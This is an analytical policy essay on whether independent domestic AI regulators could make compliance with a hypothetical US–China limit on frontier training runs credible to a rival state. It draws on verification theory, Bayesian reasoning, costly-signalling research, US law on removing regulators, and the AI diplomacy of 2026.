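# Can independent domestic regulators make AI compliance credible to rival states?

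## The problem: showing a rival that an AI agreement is being kept

An agreement to limit advanced AI would work much like an arms control treaty. Each government would accept a limit on its own conduct in return for the same limit on its rival's, and would then have to judge whether the rival was complying. In a simple version, the United States and China would each promise not to run AI training above an agreed size without first doing safety tests, for instance on smaller versions of the same system. No such agreement exists, but this example raises most of the difficulties that a real one would.

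The promise concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by running enormous numbers of calculations over data on specialised chips, mostly in data centres. Compute is the usual name for the chips and the processing they provide, and a common measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations in it.

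Compute is also the easiest part of AI development for an outsider to track. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. They point out that controls on chips are easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. They call the state trying to show its compliance the prover, and the state that examines the evidence and draws its own conclusions the verifier. Under the training limit, each government is both prover and verifier, since it has to reassure the other while monitoring it.

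An agreement may depend on whether the verifier can tell if each side is complying. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties would both gain from cooperating, yet each does better by cheating whatever the other does. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is training large systems in secret has good reason not to sign, even if it would prefer that both hold back. Their historical example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. New ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War had widened the range of deals the two governments could consider.

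### What each side has to show

Suppose American officials declare four training runs above the limit in a given year, listing the data centres used, the size of each run and the tests that came before it. Chinese officials then need to know whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the runs were as large as stated and the tests were actually done beforehand. They also need to know whether it is complete, or whether the Americans left out a fifth run. Regulated work that the prover hides and does not report at all is called undeclared activity. Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between correct and complete declarations.

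Correctness is easier to verify than completeness. The verifier knows from the declaration where to look, and a discrepancy at one of the four sites would show up in something that someone can examine: operating records, chips, test results, or the people who ran them. Completeness is harder to verify because a single hidden run would make the declaration false, and there could still be one somewhere else however many inspections come back clean. Harack and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the basic challenges of checking AI agreements.

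Some violations fall between the two. A developer might split one large run into stages that are each below the limit and report every stage accurately, without disclosing that together they form a run above it. An agreement would need a rule for when separate stages count as one run, and the verifier would need enough information to apply it.

Harack and colleagues make two assumptions that add to the difficulty. They assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so that small sites matter as well as large ones. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute produces a more capable system each year. A limit on training size would then allow increasingly powerful systems unless the parties kept lowering it. Harack and colleagues chose these pessimistic assumptions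 so that their conclusions would hold up if things go badly, not as forecasts.

A verifier working alone can use satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms control negotiators call national technical means, to see the broad shape of a rival's investment in data centres and power supply. But Harack and colleagues stress that these methods do not reliably reveal what the chips inside are computing. A building that houses a forbidden training run can look the same from above as one that answers customers' questions, so the verifier needs some cooperation from the prover to tell them apart.

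A domestic regulator, meaning a body that one country's law sets up or licenses to check AI developers there, might help with both halves of the problem, though probably not equally. A regulator that reviews only what developers file can report on correctness. To report usefully on completeness, it would need the power to search for unregistered compute, including its own government's.

### Direct and indirect verification

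Harack and colleagues sort the institutional options by who examines the evidence. In direct verification, a state or a central international institution checks the detailed behaviour of another state. In indirect verification, an intermediary, typically a domestic one, does the checking and passes on its findings. For the training limit, direct verification would have Chinese or international inspectors examine the records of an American data centre. Under indirect verification, an American regulator would examine them, and Chinese officials would receive its findings.

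An international body can verify compliance directly or indirectly. It does so directly if its own inspectors have immediate access to the people, equipment and activities in question, and indirectly if it relies on domestic agencies to judge compliance. As an example of indirect verification, Harack and colleagues describe an international organisation that assesses whether states have written agreed standards into their own law, an approach similar to those used in civil aviation, shipping and finance. They mention national AI safety institutes, which several governments were then creating, as one kind of domestic intermediary.

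They think verifiers will tend to prefer the direct form and provers the indirect one. Direct access gives the verifier more reliable information. An intermediary can make mistakes, lack access or come under pressure, and the verifier has to allow for these risks when it reads the result. The prover worries about its secrets, because an inspector who can establish how large a training run was may also learn how the developers carried it out, what data they used or what the military wants the system for. With a domestic regulator in between, the prover can decide what passes to the other side. Harack and colleagues describe a broader tradeoff of the same kind, in which a state needs openness to demonstrate compliance but believes that openness will make it less secure.

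These preferences depend on whether a state is checking or being checked, not on which state it is. American negotiators would probably want inspectors in Chinese data centres but want an American regulator's report to suffice for American ones. Chinese negotiators would probably want the reverse, and the two sides cannot both get what they want. Harack and colleagues present this pattern as likely but do not test it against past negotiations, and they take no position on which form an AI agreement should use.

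Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort, using special hardware and cryptographic checks. Until somebody builds and installs those tools, a state that wants details about a rival's training runs would have to rely mainly on people, either its own inspectors or, if the rival won't admit them, the rival's regulator. A government that refuses foreign inspectors could still offer its regulator's report, but the other state would have to judge how much that report is worth.

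### When the government is the developer

Companies build the leading models in both the United States and China today, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). As long as they do, a company could violate the training limit without its government's involvement. Suppose an American company starts an oversized run without the required tests and an American regulator catches it. The finding is embarrassing, but the government can present it to China as proof that enforcement works. A government that wants the agreement to survive also has its own reasons to want the company caught.

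This changes under a national project, a government-led programme that develops frontier AI itself or directs the companies that do. The government is then the developer, a party to the agreement and the regulator's employer. If the project breaks the limit, somebody in the government probably approved it, and a regulator who reports the violation reveals that the state has broken its promise to a rival. The rival may then leave the agreement or start an oversized run of its own. The government therefore has much stronger reasons to keep the finding quiet than it would if a company were at fault.

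It also has more ways of doing so. Depending on the law, it may appoint the regulator's head and set the budget. Where the work is classified, the government decides which sites the staff may enter and which findings they may publish. It could also keep a secret facility off the regulator's list, in which case an honest regulator would unknowingly sign an inaccurate report. The rival's officials would know all this when they read the report.

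A national project might make compliance easier to check in one respect, because it could gather large-scale training into a few known sites and leave fewer developers to watch. But a state is better placed than a company to hide a data centre, and can conceal the spending in military and intelligence budgets. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that future treaties may have to cover even those uses. It is hard to say in general whether a national project would make checking easier or harder overall.

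Outsiders also cannot always tell where a national project ends. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or copying the abilities of American models by collecting their output. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. Whether or not it was true, the episode suggests that a dispute over a company's conduct can quickly become a dispute about its government, even without a declared national project.

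### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though the talks fall well short of the training limit. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

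At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side. They match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press story on ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs but quoted an analyst who saw an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

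The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides do not have to trust each other first and need only recognise that they share certain vulnerabilities. Earlier lines of communication have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by 17 November, with the deadline for talks still ahead, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is therefore impossible to say whether a domestic regulator on either side will have any part in it. Each government also chooses whether to send an alert, and the announced terms give the other side no way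 to find out about an incident that goes unreported.

The exchange due in November was the most closely related to the training limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods would not commit either government to using them, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It is unclear whether officials have held this exchange.

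Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction at the time over American restrictions on advanced chips. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This account comes only from the American side. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge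 of military AI* (2026).

None of these announced steps limits AI development or lets either country verify what the other does. The military understanding concerns the use of AI systems and would leave both countries free to train whatever they liked. The measure that affects training most directly is unilateral. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

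### Two positions on domestic regulators

If the two governments agreed on a training limit, each would have to decide how much to rely on the other's regulators. One view is that a rival will treat any domestic body as an arm of the government it belongs to, so only outside or technical checks should count. The other is that a regulator can still build trust with a rival if its independence is visible from abroad and its country is open enough for others to challenge its findings.

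## What makes a report credible to a rival

These two positions disagree about what a regulator would report if its own government were cheating. Suppose an American regulator certifies that last year developers declared and tested every training run above the agreed limit. Chinese officials would expect that report if the United States had complied. They learn something from it only if the regulator would probably have reported something different after a violation. A report's credibility is how much it should raise a rival's confidence that the regulator's country is complying.

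A regulator can be honest without being credible, for instance if its government has hidden a data centre from it. Legitimacy doesn't guarantee credibility either. Chinese officials could accept that an American regulator has a clear legal mandate and the trust of the American public, yet doubt that it would ever expose cheating by the Pentagon. Goodwill between the two governments affects what Chinese officials conclude from a report, but only by changing how likely they thought cheating was before they read it.

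*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the problem of knowing whether a rival will keep its word. It calls for evidence of compliance that is "impossible to counterfeit", a standard no regulator staffed by people can meet. But an imperfect report can still be useful, and we can calculate how useful with simple probability.

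### What a clean report adds

Suppose that before seeing any report, Chinese officials are 70 per cent confident that the United States has complied. Suppose also that a complying state always gets a clean report. The remaining unknown is the false-clearance rate, q, the chance that the regulator reports compliance despite a violation.

Imagine 100 cases like this one. In 70 of them the state complies and gets a clean report. In the other 30 it cheats, and the regulator clears it anyway in 30 × q of them. Officials who receive a clean report know only that they are in one of these 70 + 30q cases, so their confidence in compliance should be:

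0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3q)

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. If the regulator clears every violation (q = 1), confidence stays at 0.70. If it clears half of them (q = 0.5), confidence rises to 0.82. If it clears one in ten (q = 0.1), confidence rises to 0.96.

In the formula, q describes how the regulator behaves when its government is cheating and has most reason to pressure it. Most of a regulator's record is poor evidence of this, because it comes from ordinary years and ordinary companies, when the government had no particular reason to interfere. A regulator might catch 95 per cent of violations by private companies and none by a national project. For an agreement between rivals that both run national projects, q should measure only the regulator's performance against its own government.

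Arms control researchers have a similar problem with inspection equipment. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models an inspection in which one state uses electronic devices to judge whether an object held by another is a weapon. The model accounts separately for the devices' normal error rates and the chance that the host state has tampered with them. The inspecting state can set some devices aside for authentication, so a host that tampers risks exposure. According to the paper, no model can cover every possible way of tampering. A regulator's false-clearance rate also combines ordinary error with interference. Better staff and tools can reduce the error much more than the interference, and a foreign state can't set aside some of the regulator's officials for testing.

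The rival therefore has to estimate q. Suppose an American regulator would miss only one government violation in ten, but Chinese officials think there is an even chance that the government controls its findings, in which case it would clear anything. Averaging the two possibilities gives a q of 0.55, and a clean report raises their confidence to 0.81. If they knew how rarely the regulator missed violations, the same report would raise it to 0.96.

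A long series of clean reports may not help much either. Suppose a state either cheats every year or never does, and the regulator has an independent 50 per cent chance each year of catching it if it cheats. Five clean reports would then raise confidence that the state is complying to 0.99. But if the regulator fails because the government has hidden a site from it, it will probably fail in the same way every year. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the regulator will miss the cheating every year, and it is otherwise certain to detect it, five clean reports are worth the same as one, and confidence stays at 0.82. Weapons inspectors get around this problem partly by choosing for themselves what to examine. According to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a paper on detecting nuclear warheads in orbit, most verification regimes rely on some form of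 random sampling.

It is optimistic to assume that a complying state always gets a clean report. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspection models that allow for false alarms as well as missed violations. If the regulator wrongly accused a complying government one time in ten, a clean report with a q of 0.5 would still raise Chinese officials' confidence to 0.81, so occasional false alarms barely weaken a clean report. But if the regulator reported a violation, their confidence would fall to 0.32, and they might leave an agreement that the United States was in fact keeping.

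### How much confidence a rival needs

Whether 0.82 is enough depends on what the rival could gain and lose. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models a state deciding whether to cooperate with another state that may be unreliable. If both cooperate, the first state gains b. If it cooperates and the other reneges, it loses d. If it refuses to cooperate, it gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other state will keep its word, cooperating is better on average than refusing only if pb is greater than (1 − p)d, that is, if p is greater than d/(b + d).

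Under the training limit, b is what China gains when both countries hold back, and d is what it loses if it holds back while the United States secretly goes ahead. If the loss is nine times the gain, China needs a confidence of 0.9. Starting from 0.7, a clean report can provide this only if q is below about 0.26. The regulator would have to catch roughly three out of four violations by its own government. The requirement changes quickly with the stakes:

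| Loss from being cheated, compared with the gain from cooperating | Confidence needed | Highest false-clearance rate that is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | Any, since 0.70 is already enough |
| 3 times | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 9 times | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 19 times | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 99 times | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Prior suspicion also matters. If Chinese officials started at 0.5 and needed 0.9, q would have to be below 0.11. If they started at 0.85, a regulator that missed six violations in ten would be enough. Domestic regulators are therefore most useful between states that already partly trust each other, although states with less trust need reassurance more.

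Nobody has measured these stakes for an AI agreement, and the two governments would probably disagree about them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily give any country the power to do this, but point out that foreign governments may fear it anyway. A government with that fear would expect an enormous loss if it were cheated, so hardly any regulator could satisfy it. A rival that is unsure whether AI could give a country such power needs less reassurance. A less reliable regulator might also be enough for a state that reduces its own potential loss, for instance by keeping its researchers and data centres ready to resume work if it discovers a violation.

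### Adding a second check

A rival would rarely depend on one source. Suppose China has a second check, such as its own intelligence, which misses 40 per cent of violations. The American regulator has a q of 0.5, and neither source finds a violation. On its own, the regulator's report would raise China's confidence to 0.82 and the second check would raise it to 0.85, both short of 0.9.

If the two checks fail independently, both miss a violation 20 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4). Confidence after two clean results is then 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 0.92, which is enough. But if they fail together as often as possible, the regulator misses every violation that the second check misses. Both then miss a violation 40 per cent of the time, and confidence is 0.85, the same as with the second check alone.

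Checks tend to fail together when they share a weakness. If the government draws up the list of data centres for both the regulator and a visiting foreign team, both will miss any data centre it omits. The same applies to a parliamentary committee, an inspector general or an outside auditor that works from the government's list. A country could have all of these bodies, staffed by conscientious people, and still give its rival little more assurance than one of them would.

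Two checks with different weaknesses can catch more violations than two whose errors are statistically independent. A regulator with access to company records may be good at finding false statements about declared training runs but poor at finding secret data centres, while a foreign intelligence agency may have the opposite strengths. In the extreme case, each check catches everything the other misses. This advantage is unreliable, however, because a government that intends to cheat will look for the method that the two checks together are least likely to detect. The false-clearance rate for that method is the one that matters, since an average over all kinds of violation could make the system look much safer than it is.

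Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use similar reasoning in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, where they propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, ranging from security features in chips to interviews with staff. They treat declared and undeclared computing as separate problems and want several layers to cover each. Some layers are more open to government influence than others. For example, they note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A rival also cannot simply insist on checks outside the control of the state being checked, because, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes, states often give up arms treaties to protect military secrets.

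### Cheap talk and costly signals

Chinese officials have to infer q from what the American government says and does, knowing that a cheating government would want to look like a complying one. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in military crises.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, known as cheap talk, often fail to convince a rival. In its model, one state decides how much to take from another without knowing whether the other will fight. Before that decision, the threatened state can announce what it would fight for. If the announcement carries no penalty, the threatened state will say whatever leads its opponent to take the least, however willing it is to fight. The opponent knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement.

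Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to say something similar even if it was bluffing. A few days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. A compliance report that a government can rewrite has the same weakness. It may be accurate, but the government would have issued the same report if it were cheating, so q is 1.

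Cheap talk can carry information. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites Crawford and Sobel's result that communication can be more precise when the parties' interests are closer. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that cheap talk can change how even adversaries see each other's intentions. In that model, a threatened state can arm or find new allies, so a hostile statement may have consequences for the state that makes it. A false claim of compliance is safer for the speaker than a hostile statement, at least until somebody exposes it.

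A costly signal is an action that a state with worse intentions would be less willing to take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to send one. A leader can sink costs by spending resources immediately, as when a government mobilises troops, or tie hands by arranging to face consequences later if the government breaks its word. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) had already examined one such consequence, the political punishment that leaders suffer at home when they back down in public, which Fearon called an audience cost.

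A government sinks costs if it spends a billion dollars on a new AI regulator. It ties its hands if it gives the regulator a legal right to publish violations without permission, because a secret training run could then cause a scandal. A rival can probably learn more from the right to publish than from the spending, though the expensive regulator may look more impressive.

Patell and Guest explain why sunk costs work badly here. A state that is about to gain a decisive advantage in AI wants its rivals to stay calm whether its intentions are peaceful or aggressive. An aggressive state may want this even more, because it expects to gain more from the extra time. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a peaceful state would accept. By the same reasoning, a government planning a secret training run might willingly fund an excellent regulator for all the other training runs.

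Martin's model makes the condition more precise. If joining an agreement is free, reliable and unreliable states will both join, so the other members learn nothing from a state's decision to join. An entry cost separates the two types if it is more than an unreliable state gains from joining and then reneging, so that it stays out, but less than a reliable state gains from lasting cooperation, so that it still joins. Patell and Guest are in effect describing a case where cheating is so profitable that no such entry cost exists. The parties would then have to make cheating less profitable, which means tying hands.

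Tied hands have limits too. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments might also lose the ability to punish a country that had moved far ahead in AI, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A new leader may also want different things from the one who made the promise, or new power may change what the same leader wants, which they call the type shift problem. A report that found no violations in last year's training runs cannot settle either worry, because both concern the future.

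They still think domestic oversight could help. For example, they suggest barring the Pentagon from using a waiver that limits what it tells Congress about certain secret programmes when those programmes involve weapons derived from AI. They expect any single measure of this kind to be inadequate, but think several together might reassure a rival.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) suggests that low-cost signals may add very little credibility. In its experiment, 1,707 American adults judged a threat between two imaginary countries. Some read that the threat carried no cost, while others read that it cost 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk costs and tied hands made the threat more believable at 10 but not at 2. A cost that the state paid in advance and recovered if it kept its word helped even at 2. An AI agreement could copy this with a deposit of money or chips that a state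 would lose if it cheated. However, the participants were ordinary Americans judging a threat to go to war, and officials judging a promise of restraint may reason differently.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. If this holds for AI, the country with the strongest national project will have the most trouble reassuring its rival, so it will need a better regulator than its rival will.

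### Informing the rival and constraining the government

A regulator can support an agreement by informing the rival about what its own government has done, and by constraining that government so that a violation becomes less likely. Schultz (1999) draws this distinction for democratic institutions in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform*. They might prevent wars because voters punish leaders for starting them, or because open politics makes it harder for leaders to bluff. His data on military disputes between 1816 and 1980 favoured the second explanation, since states were less likely to resist threats from democracies.

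Schultz could separate the two effects because they work against each other when a government makes a threat. A constrained government is less likely to carry out the threat, so its target has more reason to resist. The effects work together when a government promises restraint, because a promise not to start a secret training run is more believable from a government that would find it hard to start one.

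In the formula, informing lowers q, and constraining raises the rival's confidence before the report. Suppose the American regulator can legally stop a training run, and Chinese officials think this power raises the chance of compliance from 0.70 to 0.82. A clean report with a q of 0.5 would then raise their confidence to 0.90. Without that power, the same report would raise their confidence from 0.70 to only 0.82, which is below the threshold. So a regulator with mediocre reports may still be valuable if it can make cheating difficult.

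The two functions also support each other. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* judges inspections both by the assurance they give and by a violator's risk of discovery. If a regulator would report half of all violations, a government considering cheating faces a 50 per cent risk that its rival will find out this way, which may be enough to deter it. But the government usually knows more about the regulator than the rival does. If it has privately made sure that the regulator will stay silent, that risk is zero, even if Chinese officials still believe it is 50 per cent.

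A regulator can sometimes constrain its government without the rival state knowing. If it discovers an unauthorised run, it might quietly persuade the project's managers to shut the run down and then issue a clean report. This would help to enforce the agreement and might prevent a crisis, but Chinese officials would not know about it and so would have no reason to trust the regulator more. If they found out later, they would have good reason to doubt its other clean reports. A regulator that published every violation would avoid this problem, but the government might then give it less access.

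## Independence from whom, and how much of it a foreign state can see

The false-clearance rate depends heavily on who controls the regulator. When people call a regulator independent, they usually mean that the companies it checks don't control it. Under a training limit, a rival also wants to know whether the government can change the findings, and whether the staff could tell the outside world about a violation they found. A regulator may do well on one of these and badly on the others.

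### Developer, executive and nation

A regulator is independent of the developer if the organisation training the AI cannot choose its own inspectors, set their pay or reward a lenient report with a job. This includes functional independence, a principle also used in nuclear safeguards, which separates the people who check an activity from the people who run it.

A regulator is independent of the executive if the president or ministers cannot tell it what to find or punish it for finding something else. In a national project the executive is also the developer, so a regulator that depends on the executive depends on the organisation it checks.

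Independence from the nation is harder to achieve. The regulator's staff are subject to their own country's secrecy laws and courts. An American inspector who told Chinese officials about a classified training run would probably go to prison, and a Chinese inspector who told American officials about one could expect at least as harsh a punishment. Loyalty may keep inspectors quiet even without the threat of punishment. An inspector who believes the other side is cheating too may decide that reporting her own country's violation would only help the rival.

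Good laws and some luck can make a domestic body independent of developers and of the executive, but never fully independent of the nation, because its powers come from national law, which the legislature can change. Foreign members would help a little. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recommend reserving seats for allied governments on a proposed American AI body. A British or Japanese member might refuse to sign a false report, but Chinese officials would probably not regard an American ally as neutral.

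### What outsiders can observe

Chinese officials cannot listen to an American regulator's conversations with the White House. They can read the law that set it up, follow its appointments in the press and collect its reports. In a country that publishes its laws and budgets, an outsider can usually find out about:

- appointment: who chooses the regulator's leaders, and whether anyone outside the executive has to agree;
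- removal: who can dismiss them, and for what reasons;
- budget: who pays, and how easily they can stop paying;
- access: whether inspectors have a legal right to enter sites and read records, or need an invitation;
- the right to publish: whether the regulator can release a finding without permission, and who decides what to black out;
- the power to stop work: whether it can halt a training run itself or has to ask someone else;
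- its record of adverse findings, especially any against its own government.

The rules on removal and publication, and findings against the government, are the best evidence of how a regulator would behave if that government cheated. Access also matters, because even an honest regulator will miss violations at sites it cannot enter.

Visible safeguards can make a large difference. In the earlier example, a clean report raised Chinese officials' confidence only to 0.81 because they saw an even chance that the American government controlled the findings. If they could see enough safeguards to put that chance at one in ten, the false-clearance rate would fall to 0.19 and the same report would raise their confidence to 0.92.

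However, most of these features only show legal independence, which is the protection a regulator has on paper, rather than actual independence, which is whether it makes its own decisions in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared the two for central banks in 1992. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often governments replaced central bank governors was a better guide to inflation. A foreign state can count dismissals at AI regulators in the same way, although a regulator that always does what its government wants may never give it a reason to dismiss anyone.

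A body can also act more independently than its legal position suggests. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government ministry and has no statutory protection. It nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a way round the model's safeguards and published the result, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. This is evidence of independence from an American developer, but much weaker evidence of what the institute would publish about the British government.

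### American law on removing regulators

Legal protection against dismissal can fail. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. By law, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House alleged none of these.

Trump had already done the same at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In March 2025 he dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, whose post had the same legal protection. The only reason she received was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against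 her 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Supreme Court's reasoning. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of regulatory commissions from at-will removal. The three dissenting justices thought the historical evidence was far less clear and predicted chaos over which officials the ruling covers.

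Strictly, the ruling applies only to the FTC. Dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service considers legally precarious. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's distinct history. It did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's head. Gadinis, a law professor, concludes that any federal AI regulator would work for the president. This seems right for a new agency with ordinary regulatory powers, and a foreign government reading the ruling would probably agree.

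The ruling also means that, under an AI agreement, Congress may have to choose between a regulator that can constrain developers and one whose reports a rival is more likely to believe. The Court counts issuing binding rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing them as executive power, so the president could almost certainly dismiss the leaders of a federal agency that could order a company to halt a training run. A body that only investigated and reported could not stop developers from doing anything, but it would have a better claim to protection from dismissal, particularly if Congress housed it in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, is already there, and the president cannot remove its head.

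Congress still has weaker tools. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission acts. If the two parties shared the seats, a supermajority rule would mean that a clean report needed at least one vote from the party out of power, which a rival might find reassuring. The rule would have to apply only to clean reports, since otherwise the president's party could block adverse findings. The president could dismiss the other party's members before the vote, but the dismissals would be public and Chinese officials would see them.

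### The AI bodies of late 2026

The main American testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no general right to inspect frontier systems. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers decide whether to give evaluators access, and they grant it one release at a time under non-disclosure agreements.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The commerce secretary would still appoint CAISI's director. The draft would also exclude China from the international coalitions it sets up to promote AI standards, unless the US trade representative certified that China was complying with world trade rules.

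Its most important proposal for credibility is a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by CAISI that would examine large developers' safety measures. In July a bipartisan group introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*).

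The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains strong rules on independence from developers. To get a licence, a verifier would need to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could lose the licence if that changed. It would have a right of access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report at least every six months and would have to disclose any important restrictions the developer placed on its access. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, which would give verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient.

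The bill does much less to keep the verifiers independent of the executive. Its licensing conditions include no matching test of independence from the government. The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary, who would grant and revoke licences. The president could not dismiss a private verifier directly, but could press either official to revoke its licence.

The executive would also control much of what happens to a finding. A verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who alone could suspend work on the model. Under the June draft, the verifier would notify federal and state attorneys general, who could go to court. Fathom, an advocacy group for licensed verifiers, welcomed this in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* as accountability without a government veto. The court route has another advantage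 for a rival state, because someone outside the federal executive could start a case.

Developers, not verifiers, would publish the FRONTIER Act reports, after redacting material for reasons that include trade secrets and national security. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, and if officials challenged one as too broad, the under secretary would decide. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. If Congress widened that review to cover independence from the executive, a rival would get useful information from a source outside the president's control.

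The other federal proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported within days that the administration was considering something similar. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

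Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the way banks paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Control by the executive is also a problem. Early reports said the body would answer to the SEC, whose commissioners the president can probably now dismiss, while Gadinis wrote in September that it would answer to a Treasury official. The administration later circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had run into trouble. In late October, DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) described a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, as still shaping the government's relationship with developers.

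Chinese readers can follow all this in the open press. 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查* reported on a Chinese financial news site that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the FINRA proposal. 虎嗅网's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), an article on the lessons for China, relayed the criticisms by Nguyen and colleagues and put the lack of independence first, though its concern was industry funding. For a training limit between governments, the chief of staff's involvement may matter more.

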